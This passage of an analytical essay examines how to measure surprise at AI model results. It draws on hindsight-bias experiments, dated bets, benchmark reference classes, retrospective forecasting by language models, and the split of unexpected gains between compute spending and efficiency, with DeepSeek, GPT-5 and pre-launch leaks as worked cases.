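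GPT-6 Astra's results were just as uneven. When Lee gave it an overall score of 166, it had a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It performed about as well as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a rival index from Artificial Analysis, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. But Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one, had fallen from 92% to 51%. An analyst who picked a measure after seeing these results could have reported either a large improvement or almost none.

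Sometimes the most relevant measure has no past results to extrapolate from. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Without earlier results on the same tasks, we can't use a trend to judge whether this was worse than expected.

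## Recovering what people expected when no forecast was recorded

A trend line shows what an analyst could have extrapolated before a release, which may differ from what people expected. Asking people afterwards what they expected can give misleading answers, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error known as hindsight bias.

### Why asking afterwards fails

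*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

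In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one set of groups, the probability of a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%, cutting its surprisal from 1.6 bits to 0.8. On average, the odds of the reported outcome roughly doubled, and they rose most for outcomes that had seemed least likely. For an unlikely event, doubling the odds removes about one bit of surprisal.

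Some of this increase could be reasonable, because an outcome can teach people something about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore told 80 other students the outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcomes. The average shift was still 9.2 points. When another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, knowing the outcome shifted their guesses by 8.7 points.

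The students also judged the evidence differently. One fact they rated was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, while students given no ending rated it at 4.3. People who look back for signs that a strong AI model was coming can make the same mistake.

Even people who did make a forecast can misremember it. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to forecast possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them without warning to recall their forecasts. After two weeks, 67% of students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and after three to six months, 84% did. According to a line the researchers fitted to the results, students typically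 remembered a 20% forecast for such an event as about 61%.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, with an effect of 0.12 when all comparisons were combined. The other may not be independent of it, since both looked at depressive symptoms and reported their results in almost the same words. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

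Researchers may be less prone to hindsight bias than many assume. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, describes a 2026 study of 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Those who had registered their predictions in advance found their results no more or less expected than those who had not. The bias is probably real but uneven, so an analyst can't correct for it by adding the same amount of surprisal to everyone's recollections. Since the bias usually makes the past look predictable, a later admission of surprise, like those about ChatGPT and GPT-4 that *Language models surprised us* collected, is better evidence than a later claim to have expected what happened.

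### Dated bets, statements and questions

The strongest substitute for a recorded forecast is a dated bet. Suppose that in 2021 a researcher had staked $100 against a colleague's $400 that a model would score 50% on MATH within a year. The bet would make sense for the researcher only if they thought the chance was at least 100/(100 + 400), or 20%, and for the colleague only if they thought it was at most 20%. If a model then scored 50%, the surprisal would be at most 2.3 bits for the researcher and at least 2.3 bits for the colleague. A bet therefore puts a limit on each person's belief, but it is weak evidence of typical opinion because people bet when they disagree.

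A dated written statement puts less at stake for its author but can set a similar limit on the probability they gave an outcome. In August 2021, for example, Steinhardt wrote that his own range for MATH in 2025 might not have reached 50%. If he meant an 80% interval, he gave a score above 50% by 2025 roughly a 10% chance, and if he meant a 90% interval, roughly 5%. He can't have thought such a score more likely by June 2022, three years earlier. The actual score of 50.3% that month therefore had a surprisal of at least 3.3 or 4.3 bits for him, although he never published a forecast for 2022.

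The thresholds in old forecast questions are weaker evidence. People usually write questions whose answers seem uncertain, so a threshold hints at what they thought possible. The top band in Manifold's market on FrontierMath started at 30%, which suggests that its creator saw little need to separate higher scores. But some thresholds come from a mechanical rule. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked whether British economic growth would exceed the previous quarter's figure, so its threshold doesn't reflect a forecast. The range offered can also influence the answers. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) found that people gave higher forecasts when their slider had wider bounds.

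A benchmark paper's comments on the benchmark's difficulty are even weaker evidence of what people expected. The MATH paper observed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms. *Language models surprised us* takes this to imply that high scores were some way off, but the MATH paper gave no date. Its conditional claim also held up fairly well, since most of Minerva's gain came from extra training and majority voting rather than size. Benchmark creators also have a reason to stress difficulty, since few people want an easy benchmark. One reader of the post looked through MATH and concluded that many of its problems, perhaps most, were simple plug-and-chug exercises.

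### Asking people who have not seen the result

Social scientists can collect expectations after a study is designed but before anyone knows its results. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt launched a website for this, the Social Science Prediction Platform, which has gathered 76,313 predictions about 150 studies. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* explains that researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other people, mostly academics, predict what the study will find. If readers later call the finding obvious, the researchers can check whether anyone predicted it.

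DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Experts in a study's field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. An analyst should therefore be wary of giving extra weight to the most confident forecasters.

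An AI company or an evaluator such as METR could run the same kind of survey between testing a model and publishing its scores. Surveying people after publication is much harder. Those who still haven't heard the result probably follow AI less closely than the people whose expectations matter, and they may have seen what competing models can do. Seeing those other results can affect even their memory of what they used to think. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, which repeated an experiment by Groß and colleagues, found that people's recollections of their earlier estimates also shifted after they learned the true values for other items of the same kind.

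### How fast earlier benchmarks rose

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. For a new benchmark, the natural class is the record of how quickly scores rose on earlier ones. The scores already given for several benchmarks can be compared on the log-odds scale:

| Benchmark | Period | Best score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Within a year | 7.3% to 49% | 2.5 |
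| MMLU | September 2020 to August 2021 | 43.9% to 49% | 0.2 |
| MATH | Early 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 2.6 |
| MMLU | March 2022 to March 2023 | 67.5% to 86.4% | 1.1 |
| MATH | June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% to 69.6% | 0.8 |
| FrontierMath | Late 2024 to end of 2025 | 2% to 40.7% | 3.5 |
| OSWorld | Late 2024 to end of 2025 | 24.5% to 72.6% | 2.1 |
| Cybench | Late 2024 to end of 2025 | 45% to 82% | 1.7 |
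| SWE-bench Verified | Late 2024 to end of 2025 | 55% to 80.9% | 1.2 |

The three benchmarks that started below 10% gained 2.5 to 3.5 logits in a year or a little more, while those that started above 40% gained 0.2 to 1.7. If a new benchmark starts at 5%, a gain of 2.5 to 3.5 logits would raise the best score to between 39% and 64%.

That range is probably too high, because people forget the benchmarks that stayed hard for models. A fairer reference class would include every benchmark that meets a fixed rule, such as all language benchmarks published in the previous five years with a starting score below 10%. It should use only information that was available on the date in question. Of the rows in the table, only LAMBADA and the early period of MMLU were available to someone forecasting MATH in August 2021.

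### Language models that forecast from old material

A newer substitute is to have a language model make the missing forecast now, using only material published before a past date. Wang and colleagues built a system for this and tested it on 287 yes-or-no questions dated 1 July 2026, on subjects from central bank decisions to film openings. A model could make up to 100 searches and page requests per question. Its search results came from an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date, old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles, and a live web search. Before the forecasting model saw a web page, a second model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, judged whether the page's text had been public by 1 July. The system also blocked prediction markets so that models could not copy their prices.

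The researchers scored each model by the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The highest score was GPT-6 Astra's 58.4 with search, up from 54.3 without it. All eight models scored higher with search. On 54 questions that matched contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

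The method is still unreliable for any single question. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. In an earlier run of an older version of the system, dated 1 March 2026, searching the archive changed three models' scores on 232 questions by between −1.5 and +0.5 points.

Later knowledge can leak into these forecasts through a model's training data, and restricting the model's searches doesn't remove it. The forecast date must therefore fall after the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest material in that data. GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff of April 2026, so it could forecast Claude Fable 5's June 2026 score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cutoff in June, so its training data might already include that score. For MATH in 2021 or GPT-4 in 2023, every capable current model was trained on later material, and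 a model old enough to qualify would probably forecast badly.

Searches can also leak later information. An old web address may now lead to an updated page, an old article may appear beside new headlines, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of later events. The reviewing model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, and it found later information in only 14 that the quicker review had let through. Searching only the archive, which contains nothing saved after the forecast date, gave about four fifths of the improvement, so leaks through search can't explain most of it. But the archive was much less useful for technology questions, where the best evidence is often on company websites.

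The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Someone reconstructing expectations for an AI model is likely to ask about a benchmark because the model's score on it was striking. Asking about every benchmark the company reported for its previous model would reduce this problem.

Language models also tend to give intervals that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions. The best model's intervals contained the true number 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's 61.5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals would have to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 90%.

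A forecast made this way estimates what a diligent reader could have concluded from public evidence. People often miss that evidence, so even an accurate forecast may not show what they believed at the time. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters apparently overlooked the Minerva announcement. A model searching an archive would probably have found it and forecast higher scores. A model can also be about as accurate as a market without matching its forecasts, since two forecasters can have the same average score and disagree on most questions. An analyst could measure the usual gap between the model's forecasts and people's by running the model on questions that people answered at the time.

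### Reporting surprise under several expectations

Each substitute for a recorded forecast has flaws, so an analyst should calculate the surprise under a range of plausible expectations. The analyst first chooses whose expectation to reconstruct, for what date and about which result. The analyst then converts any dated bets and statements into limits on probabilities, and adds forecasts from a trend line and from a reference class chosen by a stated rule. A language model's forecast can be included too, with a wider interval, if its training cutoff is early enough. Finally, the analyst reports the surprisal under each expectation.

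The MATH result of June 2022 can serve as a test because the contest's real forecast is available for comparison. The calculations below start from 6.9% and, as with the crowd's forecast earlier, assume bell curves on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Evidence available in August 2021 | Expectation for June 2022 | Tail surprisal of 50.3% |
|---|---|---|
| MATH rises as slowly as MMLU did at first | Median of 8% | 12 bits |
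| Steinhardt's written statement | At most a 5% to 10% chance of reaching 50% | At least 3.3 to 4.3 bits |
| Slow and fast rises equally likely | Even mix of medians of 8% and 47% | 2.2 bits |
| MATH rises as fast as LAMBADA did | Median of 47% | 1.2 bits |
| For comparison: the crowd's recorded forecast | Median of 12.7% | 8.5 bits |

The crowd's 8.5 bits is within the reconstructed range of 1.2 to 12 bits, but that range is too wide to show how surprised people were. Steinhardt's statement narrows it most by ruling out the two lowest figures for him, and probably for many of his colleagues, since he believed he expected faster progress than most of them did. The LAMBADA figure also deserves less weight because a reader suggested that comparison only after Minerva's result was known. Without the crowd's forecast, an analyst could fairly report that the result surprised Steinhardt by at least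 3 bits, but that how much it surprised an outsider depended on which earlier benchmark they expected MATH to resemble.

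## Separating surprise about spending from surprise about efficiency

A model can beat its forecast because the developer used more training compute than expected, or because training produced more capability per operation than expected. Both causes can leave the same residual, but they have different implications for later models.

To separate them, an analyst needs a function $f(C)$, the score expected on the release date from a model trained with compute $C$. If the forecaster expected compute $C_0$, the original forecast was $f(C_0)$. The developer actually used $C$, and the model scored $y$. Adding and subtracting $f(C)$ divides the residual in two:

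$$y-f(C_0)=\underbrace{f(C)-f(C_0)}_{\text{spending}}+\underbrace{y-f(C)}_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The function already includes the efficiency growth the forecaster expected by the release date, so the efficiency part of the surprise is only the difference between actual and expected growth.

Over a limited range, scores often rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the slope is $b$ points per tenfold increase, the part of the surprise due to spending is $b\log_{10}(C/C_0)$, where $C$ is the compute used and $C_0$ is the compute forecast. Suppose the forecast was 60 points at 2×10²⁵ operations, and the model scored 68 at 5×10²⁵. The developer used 2.5 times the expected compute, and $\log_{10}(2.5)$ is about 0.4. If $b$ is 6, spending explains 2.4 points of the 8-point surprise and efficiency explains the other 5.6.

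The answer depends heavily on the slope:

| Points per tenfold increase | Spending | Efficiency | Efficiency as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 186 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The last column shows how many times more compute the developer would have needed to reach 68 points at the expected efficiency. A figure as high as 186 suggests that the assumed slope is too low.

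The efficiency part is whatever remains after the calculation, so it also includes measurement error, leaked test questions and luck.

### Estimating the slope

A developer can estimate the slope from its own smaller training runs, much as OpenAI predicted GPT-4's training loss in advance. Outsiders have to use published models, which differ in age and developer as well as in compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated spending from efficiency with a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression relates each model's log-odds on MMLU-Pro to its training compute, with separate terms for the release period and the developer. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Among the major developers' models, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47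 for the larger half.

If the scores of 60 and 68 in the invented example were MMLU-Pro percentages, spending would account for 90% of the surprise using the slope of 0.79, 53% using the large-model slope, and 125% using the small-model slope. A share of 125% would mean that the model was less efficient than expected.

Mertens and colleagues also broke down the improvement between two record-setting models, from Llama 2 70B at 30.2% to GPT-4.5 at 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, progress shared across the field 0.7 and the developer's own techniques 0.3, while factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. However, compute's share of the surprise can differ from its share of the progress. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the growth in compute would attribute none of their surprise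 to spending, even if compute produced most of the progress.

The result for GPT-4.5 also depends on an outside estimate of its training compute, about 4×10²⁷ operations, and the researchers acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. Tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, and figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* imply about 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That would put GPT-4.5 at about 10²⁶, a fortieth of the estimate in the regression. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, a fortyfold error would shift the result by about 1.3, enough to account for the whole negative term. GPT-4.5 may therefore look inefficient only because the estimate of its compute is too high. Compute was still the main driver of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues dropped every model whose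 compute estimate came from the same source as GPT-4.5's.

tmychow estimated the slope from a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Efficiency probably changed little in that time, so the differences between them mostly reflect compute. Extending their trend from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 showed that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its extra compute predicted. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI was nevertheless dismayed, because a smaller Anthropic model seemed better at coding. On this evidence, GPT-4.5 was on trend for its compute, and the surprise was that a rival had done better with less.

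### Answering time, post-training and data

Developers can also improve a score by letting the model use more compute when it answers. Suppose the model in the invented example used ten times as much compute per answer as the forecaster had assumed, and each tenfold increase adds 3 points. Training compute then explains 2.4 points of the surprise and compute per answer explains 3.0, which leaves only 2.6 points for efficiency.

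Answering compute can have a large effect on scores. Voting among 64 solutions raised Minerva's MATH score by nearly 17 points, which works out to 0.38 in log-odds per tenfold increase in answering compute. An analyst who looked only at training compute would have attributed all of that gain to efficiency.

Longer answers don't necessarily mean unexpected spending, however, because harder tasks take more work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin withdrew much of his earlier argument that over half of the gains in 2025 may have come from extra compute used in answering. He cited a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks, which found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Surprise about spending should therefore be measured against the compute expected for a task of that length.

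Dollars are a poor substitute for operations because prices change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, but attributed only about a factor of three to better algorithms. But according to Wiblin, the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, after compute had become about 30% cheaper each year for a decade.

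The return on training compute also depends on whether it is used for pre-training or post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer refines it, for example by rewarding correct solutions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until reasoning methods arrived in September 2024. After that, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training adds only 2% to the total. An analyst who tracked only the total would attribute nearly the whole gain to efficiency.

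Better data can also hide spending through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the larger model's training compute. Analysts usually leave out the larger model's compute, which makes the small model look remarkably efficient.

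### Steinhardt's accounting for MATH

Forecasters can check these parts separately if they write down where they expect improvement to come from. Steinhardt did so alongside his July 2022 forecast for MATH. After a fine-tuned GPT-4 set the record that settled the question, he estimated in *AI forecasting two years in* what had actually contributed:

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated contribution |
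|---|---|---|
| Larger model | About 2 points, if it happened | +5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | +2 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 points, if it happened | +4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 points, perhaps 10 | +8 |
| Mathematical training data | About 5 points | −1 |
| Better choice among several answers | 8 points, perhaps 25 | 0 |
| Total | About 14 points | +18 |

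Larger models and more data both require more compute, so spending accounts for 7 of the 18 points and efficiency for 11. Steinhardt found it easy to imagine a 14-point gain from better reasoning, mathematical data and choosing among answers, all of which count as efficiency here. Measured against those 14 points, spending contributed 7 points more than he expected and efficiency 3 points less.

His final forecast also drew on past trends and was only 3.4 points too high, so the total was close even though its parts were wrong in opposite directions. The split between spending and efficiency also depended on the contest rules, which disqualified a method of choosing among answers that was worth about 10 points. With that method, efficiency would have been about 7 points above his expectation instead of 3 below.

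These contributions are informed guesses. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and the 8 points for reasoning came from an experiment on another mathematics benchmark, where training a model on its own successful solutions raised the score from 74% to 82%. Together, the contributions fall slightly short of the actual gain of 19.3 points.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's share price fell 17% as R1 drew attention, and many people took the models as proof that frontier AI needed far less money than they had thought.

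Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) estimated the training cost. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes about 3×10²⁴ operations, assuming the usual six per active parameter per token. The training run would have cost about $5.3 million at $2 per chip per hour. R1's additional training probably cost around $1 million, though DeepSeek did not publish enough detail to calculate it. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

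In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with past trends. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling by a factor of about four a year. He was writing in January 2025, 9 to 12 months after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so he expected an equally good model to be three to four times cheaper by then. V3 was somewhat worse, which he thought was equivalent to a factor of two in compute, so a model about eight times cheaper would have been normal.

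Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, his method gives V3 an expected cost of roughly $2.5 million to $9 million, and the actual $5.3 million is well within that range. V3 would look expensive if costs were falling by a factor of ten a year, which gives an expected cost of about $1 million to $4.5 million, and cheap if they were only halving each year, which gives $5 million to $15 million. The calculation supports Amodei's claim that V3 was not a large departure from the trend, but not his suggestion that it was probably behind the trend. He also had an interest in the question, as a competitor arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

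Epoch AI, which does not compete with DeepSeek, reached a similar view in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. It notes that V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute, and judges this impressive but not highly unusual. The efficiency surprise would have been large for someone who had assumed that all good models needed Meta's budget, but small for someone who had followed the efficiency trend. The second person would also have learned that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the gain.

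The popular comparison also set the cost of one training run against American companies' entire budgets. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek itself said its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Amodei cited reports that the company had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion.

R1's price gave an even more misleading impression of efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which performed about as well. Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin. Amodei also says that adding reasoning to a strong model was temporarily cheap because every company was still spending very little on that stage of training.

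### GPT-5

Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer, continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ operations to pre-train GPT-5. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

If GPT-4.5 used about 10²⁶ operations, GPT-5's training compute was more than a factor of ten below the old pattern, yet its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was on trend. A forecaster who had extended both trends would have been wrong about how OpenAI would make the model, but the headline residual would have been close to zero because a large negative surprise about spending and a large positive surprise about efficiency cancelled out.

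According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because new post-training methods could match GPT-4.5's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this varies between benchmarks. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more specialised data, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors to release something soon.

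Under a broader definition, spending rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development increased from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. An analyst can define $C$ as the compute for the final training run or as all research compute, but has to use the same definition for the forecast $C_0$.

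Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute had been growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and once it made up a large share of the total, tripling it would no longer be cheap. Some of the surprise about GPT-5's efficiency therefore came from a temporary opportunity to scale up post-training cheaply.

### How fast efficiency normally grows

Judging whether efficiency was surprising requires an estimate of its normal growth, and published estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Lower estimates usually hold more factors constant. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, fixes both the data and the model size, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests changes in model design and training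 methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead follows capability across many benchmarks. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, combined several kinds of evidence and attributed 55% of progress to software. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level.

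| Source | Yearly factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Fixed data and model size |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | Model design and training methods at 10²³ operations |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Cost of running open models at a given score |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | Progress shared across developers on MMLU-Pro |
| Amodei | 4 | Informal guess about training |
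| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Many benchmarks; other methods give 10 and 20 |
| Lifland | 6.3 | Overall guess, against 4.5 from compute |
| Epoch AI | 10 | Overall guess, including post-training |
| MIRI | 60 | Cheapest model to reach a given level |

Several estimates cluster around 3 or 4, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes how closely three of them match. One of those three is Amodei's guess, and another concerns the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. In the invented example, the model's efficiency was 8.6 times what the forecaster expected. That is more than three years of progress if efficiency doubles each year, but less than seven months if it grows fiftyfold a year.

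MIRI's figure is the wrong baseline for a model that sets a new record. A developer catching up can learn from published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

Efficiency may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports small experiments in which replacing an older type of neural network with a modern Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3×10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of over 20,000, though Epoch AI warns that this extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, spending more makes existing methods look more efficient.

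The two parts of a surprise then can't be cleanly separated. Suppose the developer in the example had found a method that gains 12 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 6. At the planned 2×10²⁵ operations, the model would have scored 63.2, so efficiency alone adds 3.2 points and the extra compute then adds 4.8. Counting the extra compute first, at the old slope, gives the original 2.4 points for spending and 5.6 for efficiency. Neither order is more correct. A Shapley decomposition, which Mertens and colleagues use to divide up differences in scores, averages over all orders. Here it would give 3.6 points to spending and 4.4 to efficiency.

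A single release is weak evidence that efficiency growth has changed. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, ordinary variation alone would make about one model in 15 at least 8.6 times as efficient as expected.

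### When the developer does not disclose compute

The main obstacle is that outsiders seldom know $C$. Costa's August 2026 audit found no training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed system selected from 2026. It found one for every model with downloadable weights, but METR had not measured a time horizon for any of those, so only seven systems had both.

Disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the weights are public, so analysts can't safely treat these gaps as random. A slope fitted to the known cases may not apply to the newest closed models, which are the most likely to surprise people. Costa also notes that a line fitted to the seven complete cases cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of algorithms, data or answering time.

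Company accounts provide only a rough check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and finds that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they could rise sharply even if the compute used to train a particular model did not.

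When compute is unknown, an analyst should report a range. If the model in the example used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, then at 6 points per tenfold increase the spending part is between −1.8 and +4.2 points, which leaves between 9.8 and 3.8 points for the efficiency part. If the slope could also be anything from 3 to 12, the efficiency part ranges from 11.6 down to −0.4. The total surprise is still 8 points, but the analyst can't be sure that the model was more efficient than expected.

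### What each kind of surprise implies

A spending surprise often brings progress forward without changing its later pace. Wiblin interprets Claude Mythos this way. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index showed about six months of progress in three when Mythos Preview appeared, but the pace seemed to return to normal over the next two months. According to rumour, Mythos had about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous Opus models, so Anthropic may simply have trained a model of that size earlier than the trend implied. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two, as companies acquire enough chips for another much larger model, but he stresses that two data points are too few to be sure.

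A jump that came from extra compute should raise later forecasts only if the developer can keep increasing its compute faster than expected. If it only used next year's budget early, the next model has less room to improve. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress could slow considerably if compute growth slows.

An efficiency surprise can last longer, because the developer can reuse a better method in its next model and competitors can copy it. Efficiency gains may also increase spending. Amodei argues that companies put them into training better models instead of saving the money, and Epoch AI makes a similar case. A forecaster who sees an unexpected efficiency gain may therefore need to raise their compute forecast too. That adjustment should be much smaller if the gain came from distillation, which relies on a stronger model that someone has already paid to train.

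## Leaks, rumours and insider knowledge before a launch

The same result can give very different measures of surprise when compared with a forecast made a year before release and one made the day before, and both measurements can be right. The first measures how far the result departed from what people could foresee a year earlier, while the second measures how much they still had to learn at launch, after months of leaks, hints and rival releases.

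### Dividing surprisal between successive pieces of news

Suppose a forecaster thinks, a year ahead, that a company's next model has a 10% chance of scoring above 90% on some benchmark. A leaked document raises the probability to 40%, and press reports raise it to 70% by the eve of the launch. The model then scores 93%. If $p_0$ is the first probability and $p_n=1$ is the last, the total surprisal is a sum over the steps:

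$$-\log_2 p_0=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}$$

Each intermediate probability appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel.

| News | Probability before | Probability after | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked document | 10% | 40% | 2.00 bits |
| Press reports | 40% | 70% | 0.81 bits |
| Release | 70% | 100% | 0.51 bits |
| Total | | | 3.32 bits |

The result had a surprisal of 3.32 bits against the year-ahead forecast but only 0.51 bits against the forecast made just before launch, because most of the surprise had already come with the leak.

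Nobody could have filled in this table on the day of the leak, because the 2.00 bits depend on the model's actual score. If the model had scored below 90%, the leak would have lowered the probability of that outcome from 90% to 60%, and its entry would have been −0.58 bits. The Bayesian surprise of the leak is the average of these two figures, weighted by the forecaster's new probabilities: 0.4 × 2.00 − 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.45 bits.

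A leak can also leave a forecaster less sure than before. If it raises their probability from 10% to 40%, their expected surprisal rises from 0.47 bits to 0.97 bits. Leaks reduce uncertainty only on average. Suppose the forecaster had given such a leak a one-in-six chance and would have lowered their probability to 4% if nothing had leaked. The expected surprisal, averaged over the two cases according to their chances, is 0.36 bits, less than the original 0.47.

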